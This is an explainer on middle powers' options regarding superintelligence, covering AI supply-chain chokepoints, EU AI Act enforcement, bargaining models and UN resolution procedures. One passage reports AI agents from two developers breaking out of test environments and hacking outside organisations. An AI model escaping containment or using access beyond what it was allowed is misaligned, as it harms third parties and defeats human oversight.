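# What middle powers can do about superintelligence: UN resolutions, stakes in frontier AI and weapon-of-mass-destruction status

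## Middle powers and their position in the AI race

A middle power is a state that has significant economic, technical or diplomatic influence but is not a superpower. The United States and China are the two superpowers in artificial intelligence (AI) because their companies build the strongest AI models. Every other state must decide how to respond to a technology that foreign firms develop and foreign governments can restrict. For Canada, Japan or Brazil, this used to be mainly a question of industry and regulation. It is now also a question of security, because some developers openly aim to build machines that would outperform people at almost everything, and a country that alone had such machines might be able to dictate to all the others.

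### Frontier AI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as AI improves. Lawmakers need a more fixed definition, and they usually set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets it at 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated training computation falls below the threshold.

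Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is still hypothetical. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and most policy writing uses a similar definition. The fear is that ASI would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the holder could impose its will on every other state. The definition of this advantage in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely. It is deeply uncertain whether any AI system could provide such an advantage, but foreign governments may act on the fear of it long before anyone knows.

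The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any AI, which makes the term confusing. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write it wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Even a spam filter fits this definition. Senator Bernie Sanders clearly meant something narrower when he called on Congress around the start of December to ban superintelligence, and so do the governments and researchers who debate what middle powers should do about it.

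### Which states count as middle powers

In the sixteenth century, the Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero described a class of states between the great and the small, strong enough to stand without help from others. The term "middle power" came into common use in the 1940s, when Canadian and Australian officials wanted a recognised role for their countries in the new United Nations. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces the term since then and finds that there is still no agreed definition or list of members.

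*Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) describes four ways scholars have defined "middle power". The functional definition picks out states that make a particular contribution to international order. The hierarchical definition ranks states by economic size or military strength. The behavioural definition, the most popular since the 1990s, picks out states whose foreign policy is internationalist, well behaved and supportive of multilateral institutions. The identity definition accepts any state whose government calls it a middle power. None of these works very well. Canada and Australia generally rank between eighth and fifteenth of 195 states, far from the middle, and writers who say they rank by size still tend to leave out Russia, Brazil and Iran. Robertson and Carr reviewed two decades of policy in six states that call themselves middle powers (Canada, Australia, South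 Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico) and found that the concept no longer helped to distinguish or interpret them. They advise scholars to stop using it.

Governments have ignored that advice, and the term "middle power" is probably too useful to drop. But the criticism matters for anyone planning an AI coalition. Higgott (2026) thinks the picture of middle powers as "good international citizens" was always overstated, and describes today's middle powers as pragmatic states that hedge between the major powers one issue at a time. Planners therefore can't assume that a country will favour treaties, or stand by its fellow members, merely because it is a middle power.

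AI policy writers avoid much of this dispute by defining middle powers by their place in the AI industry. In 2018, *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, applied the term to prosperous, technologically advanced countries such as Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea. Later writers broadened it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and her co-authors object that wealth is the wrong test, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy models, through its market, regional influence or rules. Such a jurisdiction has to govern products made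 elsewhere by firms it cannot license or tax.

The group is very mixed under that definition. The European Union has about 450 million people and the most comprehensive AI law in the world, but Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity*, thinks the label fits it poorly because a united Europe would be a leading global power. Japan has robotics and precision manufacturing, South Korea has memory chips and competitive AI models, and Canada has the AI company Cohere, large pension funds and critical minerals. India has nearly 1.5 billion people and expects to become a great power. It belongs to BRICS with China and to the Quad, a security partnership, with the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* also counts the Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates, which have energy and capital for data centres.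 Kenya has a far smaller economy than any of these, and its influence comes mostly from writing rules that its neighbours may copy.

The United Kingdom and France are hard to classify as middle powers. Both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, with a veto over its resolutions, and Patrick lists them among the states that might resist the label. Both also rely on frontier models that American companies control. They can therefore be as dependent as Japan when they need access to a model, but much less dependent in a Security Council vote or a military crisis. Russia has the same veto and a larger nuclear arsenal, but few writers treat it as a middle power, and hardly any plans for AI cooperation among middle powers include it.

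### The size of the gap

American private investment in AI came to nearly $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The figure for China was $12.4 billion, although it leaves out a great deal of state-directed money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it on data centres and their chips.

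In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. The programme would combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion of private investment. If all of it arrives, the total will be about $35 billion, or one-twentieth of what the five American companies plan to spend this year. The public share has shrunk since the Commission announced the programme in February 2025.

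Countries that spend more on AI tend to produce more of the notable models. South Korea's science ministry, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Eight is a lot for a country with so much less to spend, but the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. China's strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close to the frontier and cost very little to obtain. That helps middle powers that want to use AI, but it also weakens the commercial case for building a rival.

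Buying the hardware does not remove the dependence either. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 corporate and institutional investors, is building models for robots and factories on roughly 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it remains exposed to American export rules. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could approach American spending. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers against developing their own frontier models, because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

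### Why the lead might keep growing

Countries have lived with spending gaps in aircraft and software. The argument that AI is different starts from the automation of AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains that the supply of skilled researchers currently limits progress, but will no longer do so once AI systems can do most of the research. Shortages of chips or energy may also ease as AI speeds up the design and production of better chips. The pace of progress then depends on how good the best available AI is at improving AI, so whoever has the best system improves fastest.

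As a hypothetical example, suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If the capability of their systems doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month delay becomes far more dangerous, because it puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64. The lead becomes permanent only if the follower cannot copy breakthroughs faster than the leader makes them.

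Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine" expect advanced AI to bring military power through missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and drones built in enormous numbers. A state with all of these could disarm its rivals with little damage to itself and shut down their AI programmes.

The same four authors have modelled the geopolitics of AI development to work out what the race would mean for everyone else if no international agreement stops it. They expect the superpowers to pour state resources into reaching ASI first, and they see three ways for the race to end. One state could win and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state could lose control of its AI, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, or a superpower that sees itself falling behind could attack while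 it still can and start a major war. Such an attack becomes more likely the more visible and predictable the leader's progress is, because the laggard can then see that waiting means total defeat.

A middle power does badly in all three cases. It cannot win the AI race, and acting alone it cannot pressure the superpowers into stopping. It can ally itself with one of them and hope for the best, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager", but even if its ally won, it would have no way to enforce anything it was owed.

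The model rests almost entirely on the assumption that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines what happens between states. The paper acknowledges this and says that the future would be too hard to predict without it. It also accepts that if AI progress levels off before machines can automate AI research, other factors would matter again and the forecast would no longer be reliable. The paper still sees a risk to middle powers in that case, because American or Chinese companies could automate large parts of a country's economy and leave its government with little bargaining power.

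There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. New technology usually takes years to spread through hospitals, factories and armies, and someone still has to build any weapon that a model designs. Forethought points out that factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors are highly complementary to powerful AI, so their owners gain when AI improves. Much of this industry is outside the United States. If several companies sell similar models and undercut one another, they may keep only a small part of the value, as has often happened with general-purpose technologies, and their customers abroad may keep the rest. Many middle powers are counting on roughly this outcome. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that they hope spreading AI through an economy will matter as much as inventing it, but it doubts that this hope would survive if AI began to speed up its own development.

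Slow diffusion is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a country that is slow to adopt AI could fall behind permanently even if nobody builds a superintelligence. RAND, an American research institute, modelled competing blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap grows until it can no longer be closed. Runaway research can cause this, but so can wide deployment, when a bloc earns returns from AI and invests them in more AI, compounding an early advantage.

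AI progress seems unlikely to stop outright. In August 2026, the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* put the probability of a plateau over the next 36 months at 5%. The sceptic could still be right without a plateau, because steady improvement would be enough to stop any one state from pulling far ahead if rivals were a few months behind and able to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt for another reason that a single winner would emerge. They expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeds, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they think this threat already restrains the superpowers. A middle power caught between two states sabotaging each other's data centres would not feel very safe, but it would have more time to act than it does in the model.

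### Middle-power cooperation after Davos

Middle-power cooperation became a common political theme in January 2026, for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. On 20 January Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the rules-based international order had ruptured and that great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that a country that negotiates alone with a hegemon negotiates from weakness and competes with its neighbours to be the most accommodating. He said middle powers had to act together "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) credits him with turning "middle power" from a descriptive label into a political doctrine.

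In the transcript *Davos 2026* (2026), Carney devotes one sentence to AI policy, saying that Canada is working with like-minded democracies so that they will not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). He offered no plan for achieving this. In March he told the Australian parliament that digital technology and AI were among five fields for joint work, and on the same day Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, took up the wider theme of acting together in New Delhi. The appeal to act together leaves open what to do. Middle powers' options are to seek resolutions at the United Nations, issue joint declarations, press for superintelligence to count as a weapon of mass destruction, enforce a ban as a coalition, acquire shares in AI companies or a claim on their profits, bargain for guaranteed access to frontier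 models, and side with a superpower or keep an independent fallback.

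## What leverage middle powers have

A state has leverage when it can change another state's choice by making one option worse or another better. Almost everything middle powers might try depends on leverage, because neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to restrain its AI companies, or to share what they build, just because Canada or Japan asks. Middle powers have things the AI industry needs, including machines, memory chips, customers and electricity. Their value in a negotiation depends on how soon the target would feel their loss, whether it could find substitutes, and how much the middle power itself would lose by withholding them, which is usually a lot.

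### Chip-making machines

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm in the world that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, the machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It is therefore the standard example of a chokepoint, a supply-chain step that few firms can perform and that is hard to replace. Germany is part of the same chokepoint because Zeiss makes the optics, and Japan's Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron sell other equipment that chip factories need. In a study of the legal contest over chips, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that ASML and the size of the European market give Europe "great leverage".

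The Dutch government could suspend export licences for new ASML machines or stop the company from maintaining old ones. Suspending licences would hurt chipmakers slowly, because they could keep using the machines they own and would face a shortage only when they tried to expand. They would feel the loss of maintenance much sooner. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing in 2025, according to The Blaze, and its engineers work around the clock to keep machines running in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

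A cut-off aimed at American AI would cost the Netherlands an enormous amount, because ASML would lose most of its income. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe in 2025, according to Casteels (2026) in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts China's share at about a fifth. Most of the rest comes from chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, the same firms that supply American AI companies. The cut-off would hit Taiwan first, even though Taiwan has no dispute with the Netherlands.

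The United States also has leverage over ASML. The light source in every EUV machine comes from an ASML division in San Diego, and the US Foreign Direct Product Rule lets the government block sales of goods made abroad if they rely on American technology or software. The rule can't force ASML to sell or repair anything, so the Netherlands could still withhold its machines. Washington could respond by withholding the light sources, which would leave every country without new EUV machines.

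Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, think Europe has leverage because the United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Casteels agrees but thinks the Netherlands depends more on the United States, which has far more alternatives to Dutch consent than the Netherlands has to American markets and components. Dutch export policy supports his view, since the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports to China in 2019 and again in 2023, both times in step with American policy.

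The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would bar the sale and servicing of advanced chip-making machines to Chinese chipmakers. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match the American controls. If they did not, the United States would extend its Foreign Direct Product Rule to any machine with even one American component. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, roughly a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

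Stanciuc reported in November, in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), that the Dutch government had called this reach into ASML's business unacceptable between partners. Parliament supported the company, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). In early December, Senator Ruben Gallego said the bill was too broad and might slip to 2027, while Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, prepared to fly to Washington to argue against it. The Dutch government has the best-known chokepoint in the industry, but it chose to lobby, and there is no sign that it threatened to withhold any machines.

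Cutting a customer off also gives that customer a reason to build its own machines. Techzine reports that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 36% to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 as controls tightened. By July a Chinese firm, Aishengna, had launched a lithography machine of an older type than EUV. According to a report carried by Euronext, it is still well short of ASML's machines, which have had two decades of improvement in speed and yield. But Chinese chipmakers may accept a worse machine if the alternative is one that a foreign government can stop ASML from repairing. The United States has more money and better suppliers than China, so it would probably respond to a Dutch embargo the same way, and faster.

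### Chips, memory and materials

Taiwan's position looks stronger still. TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover every kind of chip, so they understate how heavily AI developers depend on TSMC for the most advanced ones.

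If Taiwan stopped shipments, developers would soon run short of processors for new data centres. Chips already installed would work for years, so existing models would keep running, but the next generation of models would suffer. Taiwan would lose its most important export and the goodwill of the United States, which it relies on for protection against China, so it is hard to imagine a Taiwanese government making this threat for the sake of AI policy.

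South Korea's leverage comes from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. WITA, a Washington trade association, counts both Korean memory and Dutch machinery as chokepoints because the global AI system cannot function without either. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. A Korean embargo would hurt almost as soon as a Taiwanese one, since a processor without memory is useless. Micron could not fill the gap quickly, but it would gain customers and probably government money every month the embargo lasted, and South Korea might not win those customers back.

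The United States is already working on substitutes for what its allies supply. Anton Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica*, a post from December 2025, discusses the American plan to rebuild alliances around technology, in which allies supply chips, minerals and manufacturing and receive access to American AI. Leicht likes the idea because mutual need may survive changes of government better than shared values do. But he notes that the United States is also trying to bring home the industries it wants allies to contribute. An ally may conclude that it will be needed only for a limited time, and that deeper cooperation will only help American firms replace it.

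Raw materials are harder to replace because nobody can move a deposit. They also provide the best recent example of supply pressure that worked. China imposed export controls on rare earths and magnets in April and October 2025, and HIIA, a Hungarian foreign-policy institute, credits them with forcing the United States to compromise on tariffs. The United States produced only about 11.5% of the world's rare earths, so its industry had few other suppliers.

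Canada has critical minerals, and Japan, South Korea and Europe supply wafers and other semiconductor materials. They could restrict exports as China did, and manufacturers would face shortages once their stocks ran down. The seller would lose less than it would by restricting machines or chips, because materials usually make up a small part of an exporter's economy. But Canada could not fight a tariff war with the United States on roughly equal terms, as China could. Buyers would also respond by opening mines and factories elsewhere, which takes years but tends to be permanent.

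### Market access and regulation

The European Union's main source of leverage is its market. Under the AI Act, developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU must meet rules on transparency and on reducing risk, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce those rules by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale in the EU, and fining providers up to 3% of their yearly worldwide sales. A company with sales of $50 billion could afford the largest fine, $1.5 billion, but exclusion from the EU market would be much worse for it.

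The first serious test of this leverage is under way. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' AI agents had broken out of test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's hacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. Proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

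The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes lawyers disputing the Act's scope in October.

Regulation is therefore slow. A sales ban could hurt a company within a quarter, but the procedure for imposing one takes much longer. European businesses would also lose the model on the day the ban took effect. A developer can avoid the rules by releasing a model late in Europe, or not at all, and it can ask the US government to intervene.

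How far EU rules spread beyond Europe is disputed. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs too much. This happened with data protection, where firms had to rebuild their storage and consent systems. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Christoph that AI differs, since a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and write the extra documents only for European customers. Iradukunda disagrees about the most capable models, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. Companies that sign the code may therefore follow it worldwide.

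Outside the EU there is much less to enforce. Schwab and her co-authors mapped the rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents that twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, had in place or in preparation at the end of July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are legally binding. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so regulators must usually wait for harm. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

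These findings suggest that Brazil, Japan and Kenya would struggle to jointly set terms for OpenAI next year, although they share a vocabulary. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only five have more than one in each. The survey argues that governments could close many gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on what to prohibit.

### Capital, electricity and military support

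Middle powers can also gain leverage by offering something. The United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres, and obtained access to advanced models in return. It made no threat that Washington could retaliate against. Chatham House, a London policy institute, treats the deal as a case of aligning with the United States from a position of strength.

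Middle powers gain little leverage by threatening to withdraw or withhold capital. If a fund sells its shares in an AI company, another investor buys them and the fund gives up any later gains. Withholding new money would hurt developers only if they could not raise it elsewhere, and American firms have so far raised hundreds of billions of dollars. Investment is more useful when it buys a contractual right.

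Governments can act faster through their control of electricity and data centre sites. A government that hosts a data centre could disconnect it in an afternoon, depriving the company of that computing power. The company would then move its work to another country and never build there again. This leverage depends on the share of the company's computing located in the host country, which a sensible company keeps small.

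Middle powers also give the superpowers votes, bases, intelligence and troops. Forethought suggests that allies could support American foreign policy diplomatically and militarily to give Washington a reason to keep them strong. Withdrawing that support would matter immediately in a crisis over Taiwan but hardly at all in a quiet year. Japan or Poland, though, might then lose the American security guarantee, which is worth more to them than any AI model available today. Washington could also play one ally off against another, since it doesn't need every base it has.

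Middle powers can lose leverage when their AI companies are sold to foreign buyers. In 2014 the British government let Google buy DeepMind, then a young London AI company, for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss and wants middle powers to give themselves the legal authority to block such purchases.

### Retaliation and disunity

Any government that used one of these levers against the United States could expect retaliation. Brookings lists the likely forms: licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter rules in cloud contracts, tariffs on chips and chip-making equipment, and pressure through security relationships. Some could take effect overnight. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models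 for everyone, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks. A Dutch halt to new lithography machines would take far longer to have a comparable effect in California.

Countries acting as a group could share the harm from retaliation, but those with the main levers don't act together. In the EU, national governments decide on export controls, and the United States prefers to deal with one government at a time. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* reports that American strategy treats a fragmented Europe as more manageable, and that the lack of a common European chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining power. The EU was divided even over joining an American supply-chain initiative, which it did in June 2026 after France initially objected. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would be harder still to keep united in a dispute with the United States, which defends them. Each would also know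 that its competitors could take any business it gave up.

### The threat to supply China instead

Forethought's proposal addresses a basic problem with embargoes. If the United States refused its allies access to its best models and they stopped sending it chips, they would lose the sales and still have no access. They would do better to back down, and Washington knows it. The allies therefore need another buyer for their chips and another source of AI. Forethought thinks China is the only real alternative, and that allies should be willing to sell it chips and chip-making equipment in exchange for Chinese AI if Washington denies them what their security requires. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments would currently discuss.

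The threat is credible only if carrying it out would cost the suppliers less than giving in, and it works only if the target would lose more if the suppliers carried it out than it would gain by refusing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group of suppliers demands guaranteed access to American models, with all gains and losses measured in billions of dollars over a few years.

If the group gives in and supplies the United States without guaranteed access, it loses 80. If it switches to China, it loses 60: 25 in lost sales, 20 from American retaliation and 15 because Chinese models are weaker. The threat to switch is credible because the group would lose less by switching than by giving in. The United States gains 100 by keeping its best models to itself but would lose 150 if the group switched, partly because China might overtake it. It should therefore agree to guarantee access,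 so the group doesn't have to switch.

A plain embargo fails the credibility test because the group would lose 140 in total, with 40 in lost sales, 20 from retaliation and the 80 it would still lose from lacking access. The same happens if Washington uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule to block the sales to China, because China then has no reason to share its models. So American control over components matters even more to this plan than to an embargo.

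Disunity weakens the group's threat by making the United States doubt it. If the United States thinks the group will switch with probability *p*, it expects to lose 150 × *p* by refusing. It should agree only if this loss is more than 100, so *p* must exceed two-thirds. If the threat depends on four states, each with an independent 90% chance of holding firm, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is slightly too low for the threat to work.

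The result also changes as the American lead over China grows:

| Invented figures, $ billion | Close race | Growing lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' cost of switching to China | 60 | 100 | 250 |
| Suppliers' cost of giving in | 80 | 120 | 300 |
| US loss if they switch | 150 | 120 | 40 |
| US gain from refusing | 100 | 130 | 300 |
| Is the threat credible? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it work? | Yes | No | No |

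When the United States has a large lead, the suppliers' threat to switch to China is still credible but no longer works. The United States loses less if they switch, because it has stockpiled chips and built factories, and because China can no longer catch up even with help. It also gains more by refusing their demands, because exclusive use of the models is worth more as the models improve. The suppliers lose more by switching, because Chinese models are further behind and American retaliation is more powerful, but they also lose more by giving in. They would therefore switch and lose 250, and the United States would let them, because it would gain 300 by refusing and lose only 40. The suppliers would have done far better to strike a deal when the race was close. Forethought also expects this leverage to decline and advises middle powers to press their demands early and constantly.

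The Netherlands could also make milder threats. An article from Bond University in Australia argues that merely signalling that Dutch export controls on China are conditional would shift the balance overnight. Clingendael, a Dutch institute, describes a commercial case for easing those controls, since ASML could sell more in China and might face less pressure from state-backed Chinese rivals. It cautions that Europe would first have to decide how closely it wants to align with Washington. A signal is easy to send, but nobody would believe a second one if the Dutch backed down from the first under the MATCH Act.

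Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supply positions to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they need to avoid. It recommends that they instead make mutual dependence more visible and better organised, so that everyone has a reason for restraint. This is good advice for a government that wants to keep what it has now, but it would be a weak plan for an ally that had already lost access. The plan also still rests on an unspoken threat, because mutual dependence restrains Washington only if Washington can imagine its allies withholding something.

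### Leicht's case against governing AI from outside

Leicht supports alliances built on mutual leverage, but he is the best-known critic of using leverage to restrain frontier AI. Many campaigners and researchers who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI hope that middle powers can slow or regulate its development in the United States and China. Leicht addressed them in January 2026 in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, arguing that this hope was always doubtful and is now untenable.

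He argues that rules that use a consumer market to change how foreign companies behave work best when few politicians are watching, because officials can settle the details and firms can adapt before opposition forms. European data-protection law benefited from this lack of attention. But AI is now a matter of national strategy, the US administration watches for foreign rules that bind its companies, and European governments fear retaliation. He expects that if a provision of the AI Act became very burdensome, a developer would enlist Washington's help and avoid complying.

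He also thinks the attempt does harm. American politicians can dismiss safety rules as European imports, and announcing a plan to constrain the United States from abroad makes treaties harder to get. At home, safety advocates who ask their governments to use scarce influence on a global cause lose credibility on questions where they could help. He would rather they protect middle powers from criminals who misuse AI and from losing jobs and tax revenue to American companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) adds that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

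Leicht concedes more about chips than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that countries with large positions in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage. He calls using it "economically suicidal" but adds that they might do so anyway if the next few years go badly enough. That scenario belongs in the right-hand column of the table, where desperate suppliers carry out a threat that can no longer work.

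Schwab and colleagues tested Leicht's scepticism against the laws that middle powers have passed. They found that, outside the EU, these governments put almost no binding duties on the companies that build models, which supports his view of the present. They offer less support for his view of the future. They agree that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that constrain frontier developers, but think these countries can build the systems such treaties would need, such as incident reporting and evaluation. Leicht's prediction about enforcement will prove too pessimistic if the Commission penalises OpenAI or Anthropic in 2027 and the company changes how it tests models, and correct if Washington intervenes and the case lapses.

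His complaint about national interest doesn't apply to every use of leverage. A Japanese government that bargains for access to frontier models is pursuing its own security, and voters can see what they are getting. The government could still face retaliation, but it isn't asking its citizens to sacrifice for the rest of the world. The complaint is much stronger against plans to stop development altogether, including coordinated trade penalties against a superpower.

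Leicht has since become more ambitious. By July 2026, in an interview presented by Tom Reed, he wanted allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. A reply by the blogger guywj in *The Future's Not Set* praises his honesty about the price but warns that it may become a case for doing nothing, because governments will see no reason to act now if anything cheaper is self-deception and none of them will pay the full amount. On Danny Buerkli's podcast, however, Leicht and Buerkli discussed why middle powers may have only a few years left to act.

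## What a United Nations resolution can do

Most middle powers have no chokepoint to bargain with, but each has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, the same as the United States or China. Proposing a resolution there takes little effort and invites far less retaliation than withholding lithography machines. Governments also want to talk about AI. In the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations raised it, more than spoke about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Only five had raised it four years earlier.

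The General Assembly can only recommend. A state that ignores a resolution breaks no law, so the United States and China could keep developing superintelligence even if the other 191 members voted for a resolution against it. Yet a few resolutions have led to treaties that most states obey, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How the Assembly passes a resolution

Any member state can propose a resolution at any time. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, is a typical example. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted it that October, and Brazil, Bolivia and others then joined as sponsors. Sponsors usually consult other delegations for weeks and soften the wording to win votes.

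A draft goes first to one of the Assembly's six main committees, where all 193 members have a seat. The First Committee deals with disarmament and security, and the Second with economics and development. Voting is quick. In one UN transcript of a First Committee vote, the secretary reads out who submitted the draft, the chair unlocks the voting machine, delegations check their votes on a board, and the chair announces the result. Opponents who expect to lose can demand separate votes on single paragraphs, to cut a passage or at least put their objection on record. The First Committee held eleven such votes on the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons before voting on the whole text.

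If more states vote yes than no, the committee recommends the draft to the full Assembly, and the same 193 states vote again, usually in December. On questions of peace and security, the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the states that vote yes or no. Because abstentions don't count, a draft can pass without the support of two-thirds of the members. The draft on nuclear command passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, so it won 93% of the votes cast with the support of only 61% of the members.

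In the final text, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control over nuclear command systems. This is among the strongest verbs diplomats use, but the demand is still legally a recommendation.

The Assembly has authority over the UN's own work. It can create a body, fund it, commission a report or convene a conference to write a treaty. Such a conference can decide by majority vote, as the 2017 nuclear ban treaty conference did, so opponents can't block the text, though they can stay away. Convening one is probably the most useful thing the Assembly can do for a group of middle powers.

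### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council can give orders that all UN members have agreed, in the Charter, to carry out. Its fifteen members can declare that a situation threatens international peace and then impose sanctions or authorise force. They can also require every state to pass laws, as they did in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. But a decision needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could therefore order a halt to superintelligence development only if the United States and China both accepted it, and the order would then be useful mainly for binding other states.

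The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so a permanent member cannot keep a subject off the Security Council's agenda if nine members vote to discuss it.

The Assembly can take up a matter when a veto blocks the Council, though it can still only recommend action. It adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in 1950, after Soviet vetoes had blocked the Council over Korea. The resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace. Any nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can then call an emergency session of the Assembly within 24 hours. The Assembly can recommend collective measures such as embargoes and, if there has already been a breach of the peace, armed force.

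The results have varied with the pressure behind the resolutions. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council action over their invasion of Egypt. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and sent the UN's first armed peacekeepers, and both countries withdrew within two months, although American financial pressure on Britain was a major reason. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted in an emergency session to demand that Russia withdraw, but it kept its troops there.

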